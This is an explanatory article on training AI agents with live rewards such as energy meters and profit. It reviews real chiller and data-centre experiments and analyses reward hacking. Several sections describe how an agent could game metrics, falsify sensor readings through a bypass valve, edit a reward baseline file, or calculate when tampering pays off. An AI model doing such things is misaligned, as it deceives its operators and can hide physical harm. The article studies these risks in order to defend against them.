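# Rewarding AI agents with real-world financial and physical metrics

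## How a live measurement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. In most of the famous successes, the reward came from a game or a simulator, and for chatbots it has often come from people who rate answers. A live reward is instead computed from measurements of a working system, such as a building's electricity use, a web service's response time, or a trading account's profit.

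The owner of a building cares about electricity use, so it makes sense to reward the program for using less. But because the program acts in the same world as the meter, it may be able to affect the meter, the database that stores the readings, or the calculation that turns them into a score, depending on what it can reach.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent gets a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it gets a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's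 weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

Training aims at the return rather than at the next reward. In the simplest case the return is the sum of all rewards from the current step $t$ to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

An agent that maximises this sum will accept a bad hour if it makes the whole day better. When a task has no natural end, such as running a factory, designers usually shrink each later reward by a fixed factor per step so that the sum stays finite.

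In one of the textbook's examples, which is already close to industrial practice, an agent runs a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The agent's actions are target temperatures and stirring rates (setpoints), and lower-level controllers run the heaters and motors to reach them. The state is mostly sensor readings, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces the chemical.

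Sutton and Barto treat an agent's sensors as part of its environment. They also place the reward calculation there, because it defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable convention for separating agent from environment, and it is safe to assume in a game of chess. In a factory, it holds only if the pipework, file permissions and locked cabinets actually prevent the agent from tampering with the reward.

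### A cooling plant

Many large buildings cool their rooms with cold water. A chiller plant chills the water, pumps circulate it through the building, and fans blow warm room air across coils carrying the water. The water returns warmer, and the plant releases the heat outdoors, typically through cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments in which a learning agent chose the setpoints for two such plants. The agent's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes, so lower energy use gave a higher reward.

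A hypothetical cooling plant used 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day under its old rule-based controller. It must keep its supply water, the cold water it sends to the building, at or below 7°C. An agent now chooses the setpoints, and the operator hopes it will use less electricity without exceeding the temperature limit.

### From the plant to the learner

The path to a reward has five stages: the true quantity, the instrument, the record, the calculation, and the number the learner receives. Suppose that on its first good day the agent cuts actual consumption to 9,200 kWh, a saving of 800 kWh.

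That 9,200 kWh is the true quantity, but nobody sees it directly, so the operator relies on an electricity meter. Suppose the meter was accurate when the old controller ran the plant but has since drifted and now reads 2% low, showing 9,016 kWh.

The building management system, the computer that runs the equipment and logs its data, then stores the readings at intervals. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the interval was five minutes, or 288 entries a day. Little is lost between entries from a meter that adds up energy, but if the supply water goes above 7°C for two minutes and comes back, the temperature log may not show it. Entries also go missing or arrive late, and then someone has to choose how to fill the gap.

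The calculation turns the record into a score, and it can magnify small errors. If the reward is energy saved, the program needs a baseline, an estimate of what the plant would have used without the agent. If the baseline is 10,000 kWh and the plant uses 9,200, the real saving is 800 kWh. But if the meter has started reading 2% low, it records 9,016 kWh, and the computed saving is 984, which is 23% too high. If the meter had already been reading 2% low when the baseline was set, the baseline would have been 9,800 kWh and the computed saving 784, only 2% off. Weather also adds error, because the old controller would have used less than 10,000 kWh on a mild day too. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by switching between the agent and the old controller from day to day, so that both faced similar conditions.

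Prices also change what the score means. If electricity costs $0.20 per kWh by day and $0.10 at night, an agent that moves 1,000 kWh of cooling into the night cuts the bill by $100 but saves no energy. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the operator wants to save money or energy, so the operator has to choose between them when defining the reward.

A live measurement may be converted into something else before it reaches the learner. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) describes a system that sends each question to one of several candidate language models, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for energy use. The energy is actually measured, in joules, but the penalty depends only on a candidate's rank among the others for the same question. A candidate that comes second by one joule therefore gets the same penalty as one that comes second by a thousand. Ranking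 keeps the penalty within bounds, which helps learning, but as the paper acknowledges, a good score does not guarantee that the system stays within an energy budget. The system also logs response time and average power, but neither affected training in the reported runs.

When real outcomes are rare or arrive too late, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) recommends training a small network on past outcomes and rewarding the learner with its predictions instead. In the paper's control task, a collision predictor trained on about 50,000 recorded outcomes cut the collision rate from 26% to 14%. However, the predictor can be wrong, which adds another way for the reward to differ from what actually happens.

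### What a simulator leaves out

Most research on reinforcement learning has no such path. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, trained an agent to cool a data centre inside EnergyPlus, an open-source building simulator, and beat the simulator's built-in controller by 22%. Energy there is a quantity that the software computes. *Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems* (2026) shows how simple the computation can be. Each simulated server draws

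$$P_i(t) = P_{\text{idle},i} + P_{\text{dyn},i} \times u_i(t)$$

where $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power of a server doing nothing, $P_{\text{dyn}}$ is the extra power at full load, and $u$ is the share of its capacity in use. The program adds this up every five simulated seconds. There is no meter to drift. The true quantity, the instrument and the record are one variable in memory, and the agent's only actions are the ones that the programmer gave it.

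An agent in a simulator has no physical route to its reward unless the simulator has a bug. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Super Mario in which a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. According to the paper, the general danger arises whenever an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. With a live reward, this is normally the case even without a bug.

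However, a simulator does not protect against a badly chosen reward. The task-scheduling paper warns that if minimizing energy use is the only goal, the best scheduler is one that schedules no tasks.

### Training on the number and asking for it

An operator can have an AI system optimize a live measurement in two ways. The first is to train the system on the measurement, so that each reward changes the policy's weights. The second is to connect an already trained language model to the plant's controls and give it an instruction such as "keep electricity use as low as you can." The model then reads the figures as text and acts on them, but its weights don't change.

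Trained agents and instructed models can also come to exploit a measurement in different ways. If an odd combination of valve settings happens to make the meter read low, an agent in training may stumble on it, and training will make that combination more common whether or not anything in the network represents a meter. An instructed model isn't gradually trained toward such settings, but it already has general knowledge of meters, databases and accounting, and could work out a shortcut on its first day.

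Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in a reward. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, describes it as mostly a training problem but also documents a form that occurs without any training. When models received feedback from deliberately wrong test cases that they could not edit, even recent models often changed their code to satisfy those tests.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied both cases in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using a set of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer intended. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. With no training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score.

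Some of that gap could reflect ignorance of the task rather than gaming, because the prompts did not explain the objective. The researchers checked this on a different puzzle, a boat race in which an agent can collect reward by shuttling between two squares. Once they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, a large improvement but still well short of the maximum of about 45.

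They then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were capable enough at the start to find a habit that earned reward, and they settled into it before trying anything better. These are toy environments and the models are well behind the current frontier, so the sizes of the gaps mean little for a real plant. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more training on the same reward will fix the problem alone.

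### The case for rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known argument for using live measurements as rewards. It criticizes reliance on what it calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent trained on those ratings cannot learn to prefer a strategy that the raters undervalue, so their understanding limits its performance. For example, an engineer who rates setpoints might mark down a strange mix of pump and tower settings that would cut electricity use by 5%. If the agent tried those settings, the electricity meter would show the saving.

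Silver and Sutton therefore propose grounded rewards, signals that arise from the environment itself, and they think the supply is ample: cost, profit, sales, error rates, exam results, energy consumption and many more. Their term is wider than live reward. It covers measurements from a materials simulator, such as the strength of a proposed alloy. It also covers people's reports of how something affected them. A person who has eaten the cake and says that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, whereas an expert who grades the recipe does not. (They also want users' feedback to correct the reward as the agent learns.)

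The argument about the ceiling is strong, but its main example relies on an unusually good source of reward, a proof checker. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker doesn't drift and needs no baseline. An electricity meter also avoids reliance on a human rater, but turning its readings into a reward involves all the links described above.

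The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, hosted *RLxF*, a workshop on "world feedback", in July 2026. Its abstract names energy efficiency, response time and economic return among the goals that human judgement captures poorly. The organisers also asked for work on feedback that is noisy, delayed or only partly visible. Neither the abstract nor the *Call for Papers* (2026) lists feedback that the agent has altered.

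### Three ways to push the number up

An agent can raise a live reward in three ways without doing what the operator wanted, and all three are possible in the invented plant.

In metric gaming, the agent raises its reward without tampering with the instrument. Suppose the plant's meter covers the chillers, pumps and towers but not the fans inside the building. The old controller supplied water at 5.5°C, and the agent supplies it at 7°C, the warmest that the limit allows. The chillers work less, and the meter correctly shows 800 kWh saved. But the fans must now blow more air across warmer coils, which takes an extra 900 kWh, so the building uses 100 kWh more than before.

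Measurement tampering makes the instrument give a false reading. The agent might find that opening a bypass valve sends a trickle of very cold water past the supply thermometer, which then shows 7°C while the building gets water at 9°C. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a software example, in which a coding model forces its tests to pass without doing the task.

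Reward tampering happens later, in the program or record that turns measurements into reward. If the agent can write to the settings file and changes the baseline from 10,000 to 12,000 kWh, its calculated daily saving grows by 2,000 kWh even though neither the plant nor any reading has changed.

Papers use these terms differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of tampering in much this way. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for both, and Roger and colleagues treat measurement tampering as a special case of gaming. The distinction can be fine. Overwriting a stored meter reading is measurement tampering, because it falsifies the instrument's data, while overwriting the baseline in the same database is reward tampering. The terms are still worth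 keeping separate because the remedies differ. A more accurate plant meter would not have revealed the extra load on the fans, and a password on the settings file does not address the problem with the valve.

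## Learning from a working plant instead of a simulator

In 2022, Luo and colleagues described experiments that remain among the best-documented cases of an agent learning from live equipment. Google, DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building management systems, ran them for three months at each of two sites. One was a university, where the agent controlled a chiller plant that cools several buildings. The other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

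The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent had to learn from the plants' own records. Every five minutes it received 50 readings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running. It then chose 12 settings, including the target temperature of each chiller, the number of pumps and cooling towers in use, and the flow of condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the towers.

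The reward counted only energy use, so on its own it would have favoured switching the plant off. The building managers' other requirements therefore had to go into 83 constraints. Fifty-nine limited the agent's actions, for example by capping a chiller's target temperature. The software could guarantee that these were met because it never proposed a forbidden setting. The other 24 limited future readings that the agent could only predict, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

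### How the agent chose its settings

The predictions came from ten neural networks of the same design. Given the current readings and a proposed combination of settings, each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest value each of the 24 constrained readings would reach. The networks started from different random weights and trained on the data in different orders, so their predictions tended to be close together for familiar situations and further apart for unfamiliar ones. The spread of the predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.

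For each decision, the program first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action limits. It then discarded the risky ones. If $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a constrained reading, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation across the ten networks, and $u$ is the upper limit, a combination survived only if

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

Suppose the limit is 45°F (7.2°C) and the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F with a spread of 0.6°F. The combination fails because the peak plus the spread is 45.2°F, which is over the limit.

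The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, the predicted power plus its spread. For example, it would prefer a combination with a predicted power of 400 kilowatts (kW) and a spread of 10 kW to one with 395 kW and a spread of 30 kW, because the sums are 410 and 425 kW. Adding the spread matters because a search through 100,000 options tends to find those whose power use the networks underestimate.

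But an agent that always chooses cautiously learns little about unfamiliar settings. In 5% of decisions, the program counted uncertainty in an option's favour and chose at random among the remaining options, with better scores more likely to be picked. The two combinations above would then score 390 and 365, and the less certain one would be more likely to be chosen. Each day the team retrained the networks on the data recorded so far, including the results of these trials.

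The plants used 9% and 13% less energy under the agent than under Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned before the comparison began. The agent often ran the cooling towers harder than the controller did. This increased the towers' power use, but the colder condenser water it produced reduced the chillers' power use by more.

The agent saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the machines are near capacity and the agent has few choices left. Both runs took place in the months between seasons, so it would probably save less during a stretch of hot weeks.

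### Problems that a simulator hides

Each of these plants produced only about 300 samples a day. Standard research datasets for this kind of learning often contain a million samples, which would take one plant more than nine years to produce. The building managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks.

The old records were less useful than their number suggested. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly ever changed. A network trained on those records could predict energy use quite well, by the usual measure of error, from the weather and the building's load alone. But it was useless for control because it gave nearly the same forecast whatever the settings.

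Luo and colleagues found this by testing the networks against relationships engineers already knew. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a low load and less than one at a high load. The team took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and checked whether the predicted power moved in the right direction. They assembled a few dozen such relationships and used the combined score as the main test for deploying a new model.

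To make the networks' predictions depend more on the settings, the team cut the available readings from 176 to 50, sometimes accepting a larger prediction error. They also discarded the old controller's records, about ten times as much data as the agent had produced, and trained only on the agent's own, because only the agent had varied its settings.

The plant also changed while the agent was learning about it. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion make a chiller less efficient over months and years, and a cleaning then restores its efficiency at once, so the same settings earn a different reward before and after the cleaning. Temperature sensor readings drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. During the experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the agent's commands to the equipment.

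These changes limit what the results can show. The agent's savings grew during the trial, perhaps because it learned from more data, but Luo and colleagues note that software fixes and milder autumn weather could also explain the growth. They did not test which parts of the algorithm mattered, because each variant would have needed its own long run on the plant. The 9% and 13% savings therefore reflect the whole system, including a good deal of manual engineering.

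The team found sensors that had stuck on one value, jumped, or reported physically impossible numbers. Some sensors used different units from the limits that applied to them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team discovered others only when someone was watching the agent closely or when the agent lost control of the plant.

Another problem was that the plant's decisions play out over different lengths of time, so no single forecast suited them all. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. Switching a chiller off commits the plant for longer, because the managers did not want chillers to start and stop more than once every two hours. The order in which the chillers run matters over weeks, since each must do its share of the running. The team wrote a fixed rule for the number of chillers, left their order unchanged, and gave the learned model the decisions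 that play out within 15 minutes.

Finally, nobody had a complete list of the constraints. The managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every rule in advance. The first lists contained contradictory rules, and at times no combination of settings passed the filter. The team found other mistakes by comparing the agent with the old controller, which had been taking sensible actions that the new list forbade. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

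Those errors made the agent too cautious, and they were fairly easy to notice. A missing constraint is more worrying, because the reward covers only energy. If nobody has specified that a certain room must stay dry, the agent has no incentive to keep it dry.

### Two thermometers that disagree

The agent learned to compensate for differences between thermometers. Each chiller uses its own thermometer to reach its target temperature, while a separate master thermometer measures the water supplied to the building. In some cases the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master, so a chiller with a target of 45°F produced water that the master measured at 43°F, colder than necessary. The agent set the chiller to 47°F instead, which brought the master reading to 45°F and saved energy. This met the 45°F limit, which applied to the master reading, although the higher setting can look like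 cheating at first.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. It is one if the master thermometer is right, because then the old setting was overcooling the water and the agent corrected for a faulty instrument. But if the chiller's thermometer is right and the master reads 2°F low, the building is getting water at 47°F, above the limit, while the record shows full compliance.

The agent would behave the same in both cases, because it has learned how the settings affect the master reading and has no independent way of knowing the water's true temperature. Whether it is compensating for an error or exploiting it depends on whether the true temperature stays within the range the operator wants. An engineer couldn't tell that from the agent's behaviour alone, and would need a third thermometer or a recalibration. The records show that someone recalibrated the chillers' thermometers at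 one point, which suggests that those thermometers were at fault on at least that occasion. Even two perfect thermometers might disagree slightly, because they sit at different places in the pipework.

The agent did not cause the error in either case, so neither is measurement tampering. But a reward for saving energy favors some errors over others. If the master thermometer drifts low, the agent can supply warmer water, and the accounts record a saving. The learned correction can also go out of date. If a technician fixes the chiller's thermometer overnight, the agent will keep setting a target of 47°F, which now produces water at 47°F, until it has enough new data to adjust.

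### Which results come from live equipment

Most published savings come from tests outside a working plant. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of methods for controlling data centres. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or by replaying recorded workloads, two used a test rig or a field site, and three reported results from a production facility. These proportions are rough because the sample is small and one person classified the studies from their abstracts.

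Abstracts can mislead readers about whether a system was tested on a real plant. The abstract of *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies on a real-world cooling system and savings of up to 4.09%. The rest of the paper makes clear that the comparison was run in EnergyPlus, a building simulator, using a model that the researchers had calibrated with data from a real site. The model's average error on total plant power was 1.86%, almost half the largest saving, though some of that error would cancel because both controllers ran in the same model.

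In three recent projects, agents controlled working equipment. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Raj, Perarnau and colleagues (2026) used one to control how much power a server's processors could draw (*Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency*). Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany (*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*).

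| Work | Source of training data | Place of test | Result against the existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Live plants, with daily retraining | Two live chiller plants | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Logs from live server rooms | Two live server rooms | 14–21% less energy for air cooling, relative to server energy |
| Raj and colleagues | Logs from a live server | One live server running benchmark programs | 20% less energy, 7.5% lower performance |
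| Lademann and colleagues | Simulator | Simulator, then live factory | 18% cheaper in simulation, 4% dearer live |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator | Simulator | Up to 4.09% less energy |

### Learning from logs

Zhan et al. and Raj et al. both used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of past records before it takes control. This avoids experiments on a plant where mistakes are unacceptable, but it brings back the problem of records in which the settings hardly change.

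Zhan and colleagues had more records than the DeepMind team, with about 180,000 samples gathered over 20 months from one room and 140,000 over 15 months from the other. Their training method penalised actions that strayed far from those in the logs. They also required the model's predictions forward in time to agree with its predictions backward, a constraint taken from physics. Removing this constraint made the resulting policy less efficient in tests on a small rig with 22 servers.

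The data centre's operator was also cautious, and let the agent control four cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. This caution was sensible, because two competing learning methods saved energy on the small rig but let the air supplied to the servers get too warm. The researchers saw no violations of the temperature limits over more than 2,000 hours.

Their reward did not use an electricity meter. Leaving out a constant and the penalties for warm air, it was

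$$-\beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m$$

where $f_m$ is the fan speed of cooling unit $m$, $o_m$ is how far its cold-water valve is open, and the $\beta$s are weights. The cube is there because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing a fan by 20% cuts its term by almost half. A meter fault cannot corrupt this reward, but a worn fan that draws extra power at the same speed would go unnoticed. The researchers judged the outcome by electricity use instead, which means that the agent was not graded on the same number it had trained on.

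The saving covers only part of the cooling system. In one room, the air-cooling units drew 37 kW under the old controls and 30 kW under the agent, with the servers drawing about 620 kW both times. The agent did this by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers, whose energy use was not counted. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two before-and-after comparisons and found that the water pumps' speed and the incoming water's temperature stayed stable. This is reassuring, though the chillers' own electricity use would have been better evidence. The DeepMind experiments counted the chillers but not the fans.

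Raj and colleagues ran benchmark programs on a server while randomly varying the cap on processor power among 16 levels. The operator of a cooling plant would be unlikely to allow random settings, because they could leave tenants too hot. The experiment sampled once a second and needed only 1,291 data points, which took about 22 minutes to collect. A plant that records every five minutes would take four and a half days to produce as many, and most of them would cover the same weather.

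Their reward was the cube of the program's progress divided by the power used, so a program that runs 10% slower must use at least 27% less power to earn as high a reward. To measure progress, they modified each program to send a signal whenever it finished a pass through its main loop. Processor instructions would have been easier to count, but a processor can execute many of them while a program waits and makes no progress.

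Results varied widely between programs, which the averages in the table don't show. Most of the tests that depend on memory speed used about a third less energy and took only 9% to 14% longer, because their processors spend much of the time waiting for data anyway. Several other programs saved less than 10%. These measurements come from real hardware, but running benchmarks on a single machine is very different from running customers' work across a data centre.

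### From a simulator to a factory

The factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt allows a rare direct comparison between an agent's performance in simulation and on the real plant. Its heating network has a gas boiler, hot water storage tanks, and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The agent trained in a simulator that engineers had calibrated against the factory. The simulator's error in total energy over two days was 5% to 6%.

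In 90 simulated days, the agent supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. In three days at the factory, its energy cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 under the rules. A gap that small over three days could be due to chance, especially since the two runs started from different conditions. Those explanations are less convincing for the heat supply, where the agent's water fell 3.5°C short of its target temperature by the researchers' measure, compared with 1.1°C under the rules. In simulation, the agent had done slightly better than the rules on this measure.

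Some of the problems had already appeared in the simulator, where the agent never used the second heat-and-power unit and kept switching the storage between charging and discharging without taking advantage of changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues give three likely reasons: the agent had no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward weights may have favoured other goals, and discounting later rewards made future savings count for too little.

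Discounting has a large effect when decisions are frequent and their benefits arrive late. The agent acted every three minutes, so a benefit 12 hours away was 240 steps in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common choice, that benefit would count for only about 9% of its value, and storing heat overnight for the morning would hardly look worthwhile. A factor closer to 1 gives later benefits more weight, but it also makes the agent depend more on guesses about tomorrow's prices and demand.

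The researchers think the agent could learn directly on the factory's equipment if someone finds a way for it to explore safely with little data. A reward measured on that equipment would at least have reflected the cold water.

### Google's own data centres

The DeepMind and Trane agent used an algorithm similar to one Google had developed for its own data centres. Google's results are better known, but the public evidence for them is weaker. In 2016 Evans and Gao reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

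*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds the same weakness more widely, reporting that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and the training of language models, and that few are adequately documented. This gives some reason to doubt whether Google's data-centre controller should count as a confirmed case.

The doubt is partly about whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat describes a check in Horizon, Facebook's platform for deploying reinforcement learning, that tests whether actions affect later rewards. If they don't, the designer only needs to estimate the immediate reward of each option, and full reinforcement learning is unnecessary. By this test, a chiller plant as a whole does call for reinforcement learning, because switching off a chiller restricts what the plant can do for the next two hours.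 But Luo and colleagues left that decision to a fixed rule. The rest of their system used a model to predict the next 15 minutes and searched for the safe option that uses the least energy, which is close to ordinary prediction.

They still have a good case for the name, because the agent acted, recorded the results and retrained on them every day, and it deliberately tried uncertain settings to learn more. The name makes little difference to the risk, since any controller that retrains on the measured results of its own choices can come to rely on a measurement error, as the two-thermometer case illustrates.

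## Why changing the measurement can pay better than doing the work

Physics limits how much energy a cooling plant can save, because moving heat out of a building takes a minimum amount of electricity no matter how well the pumps are run. The agents in the two live chiller trials saved 9% and 13%. The measured saving has no such limit, since a meter stuck at zero shows a saving of 100%. An agent rewarded for the reading can therefore sometimes get more reward by affecting the meter than by running the plant well.

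### When tampering pays

The hypothetical plant used 10,000 kWh a day under its old controller. Suppose the agent could save at most 900 kWh a day by running the plant better. If it instead left the plant as it was and made the meter read 15% low, the meter would show 8,500 kWh and the computed saving would be 1,500 kWh.

Getting caught might cost something. Let $p$ be the probability that someone detects the tampering, and let $L$ be the penalty that detection subtracts from the reward, in the same units. Tampering has the higher expected reward when

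$$1{,}500 - pL > 900, \quad \text{that is,} \quad pL < 600$$

If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 12,000 kWh, or more than 13 days of honest savings, before honest control becomes the better choice.

This assumes that the agent keeps the false saving after detection. If the operator also cancels the saving, tampering is the better choice only when $p(1{,}500 + L) < 600$. A detection rate above 40% would then make tampering the worse choice even without a penalty, but at a 5% detection rate the penalty would still have to exceed 10,500 kWh.

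The agent may be able to both run the plant well and tamper with the meter. If real use falls to 9,100 kWh and the meter reads 15% low, the meter shows 7,735 kWh and the computed saving is 2,265 kWh. Tampering adds 1,365 kWh to the saving from honest control, compared with the 1,500 kWh it would add if real use had not fallen, so running the plant well barely weakens the incentive to tamper. To deter an agent that can do both, $pL$ has to be more than twice as large as before.

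The penalty also has to be included in the agent's reward. Otherwise, a fine that the company pays next year won't change the policy. Even when it is included, discounting reduces the weight of a late penalty, just as it reduced the weight of the factory agent's future savings.

### Reaching the instrument and finding the trick

Even when the inequality favours tampering, an agent can tamper only if it can reach the instrument, its surroundings or its data. It also has to find an action that works, which it can do in several ways.

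Trial and error finds short tricks easily but almost never finds long ones. Suppose an agent picks at random among 100 settings every five minutes, and one of them makes the meter read low. It will find that setting after about eight hours on average. If the trick takes five particular settings in a row, the average wait is roughly 95,000 years. The wait is much shorter if the steps along the way also raise the reward, because training then reinforces each one.

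Planning removes most of this protection. An agent with a good model of the plant can combine five steps it has never tried together, and a language model can do the same using its general knowledge. So the same equipment can be safe with one kind of agent and unsafe with another, and a simple learner's long clean record is weak evidence of what a planner would do.

### What economists found about paying for a number

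Employers have a similar problem with people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good objective measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. For example, a teacher paid by test scores has a reason to spend less time on whatever the test doesn't cover.

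Suppose there are two tasks and the employer cannot measure the second at all. The best rate of pay per unit of measured output on the first is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how much effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

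If both tasks are equally valuable and compete fully for the worker's attention ($B_1 = B_2$ and $C_{12} = C_{22}$), the numerator is zero and the employer should pay nothing for measured output. A more accurate instrument doesn't change this, because the noise appears only in the denominator. The model describes metric gaming well. If the first task is reducing metered electricity use and the second is maintaining comfort and the long-term condition of the equipment, rewarding an agent for the meter reading can be a mistake even when the meter is accurate.

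Tampering is like an extra task that raises the measured number but leaves the employer worse off. Stronger incentives don't help. If the operator multiplies the reward per kilowatt-hour saved by ten, the rewards for false and real savings both grow tenfold, and so does the penalty needed to deter tampering.

The fixed-wage remedy only partly applies to AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a fixed wage will still do a fair amount of work. A network trained from random weights starts with no such tendency, and it learns nothing from a constant reward. An already trained language model is closer to a salaried employee, because an operator can tell it to run the plant efficiently without using the meter readings as a training reward. The model will still see the readings, though, and may optimize for them.

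### When the reward itself may be false

The inequality takes for granted that someone knows which readings are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well an agent can do when it does not know this. In their model, each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent sees an observed reward

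$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function. If the instrument works in that state, $C_s$ leaves the number alone. If it has failed, $C_s$ may turn a 0 into a 1. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew everything from the start.

The first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could both be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

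The proof pairs any world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent sees the same data in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step. If it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other, and it cannot learn from more data which world it is in.

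Suppose one setting at the plant shows a saving of 900 kWh and another shows 1,500. The second saving could be real, or the meter could be misreading at that setting. More readings from the same meter won't reveal which is true, just as the cooling agent's own data couldn't reveal which of two thermometers was right.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one and no agent can learn from it. A second theorem is more worrying because its assumptions are much more favourable. Only a few states are corrupt, possibly just two, and most states have a decent true reward. The agent can never get stuck and can stay in any state it chooses. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because it seeks the state with the highest observed reward, and that reward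 may be false.

A more careful agent, which treats the reward only as evidence about the truth, can do just as badly. It can't learn which readings are corrupt, so it still ends up preferring a particular reading, which a corrupt state may produce. An agent may therefore be unsafe even if it "understands" that the reward is only a measurement.

Information from other states helps an agent detect a false reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if that reward is false, the agent observes nothing that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about a state from other states. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case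 a majority vote is always right, so three sources are enough when at most one is corrupt.

In a plant, the extra sources might be separate meters on the chillers, the utility company's meter at the street, and a heat calculation from water flow and temperature. These help only if their errors are independent. Three meters that write to one database can still expose a drifting sensor, but an agent that can edit the database can change all three readings.

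Where no second source exists, the 2017 paper suggests optimising less hard. Its method, quantilisation, picks at random among all options whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. The agent would choose among all the settings that show more than 700, instead of always using the one that shows 1,500. If few of those settings are corrupt, it will probably pick one with an accurate reading.

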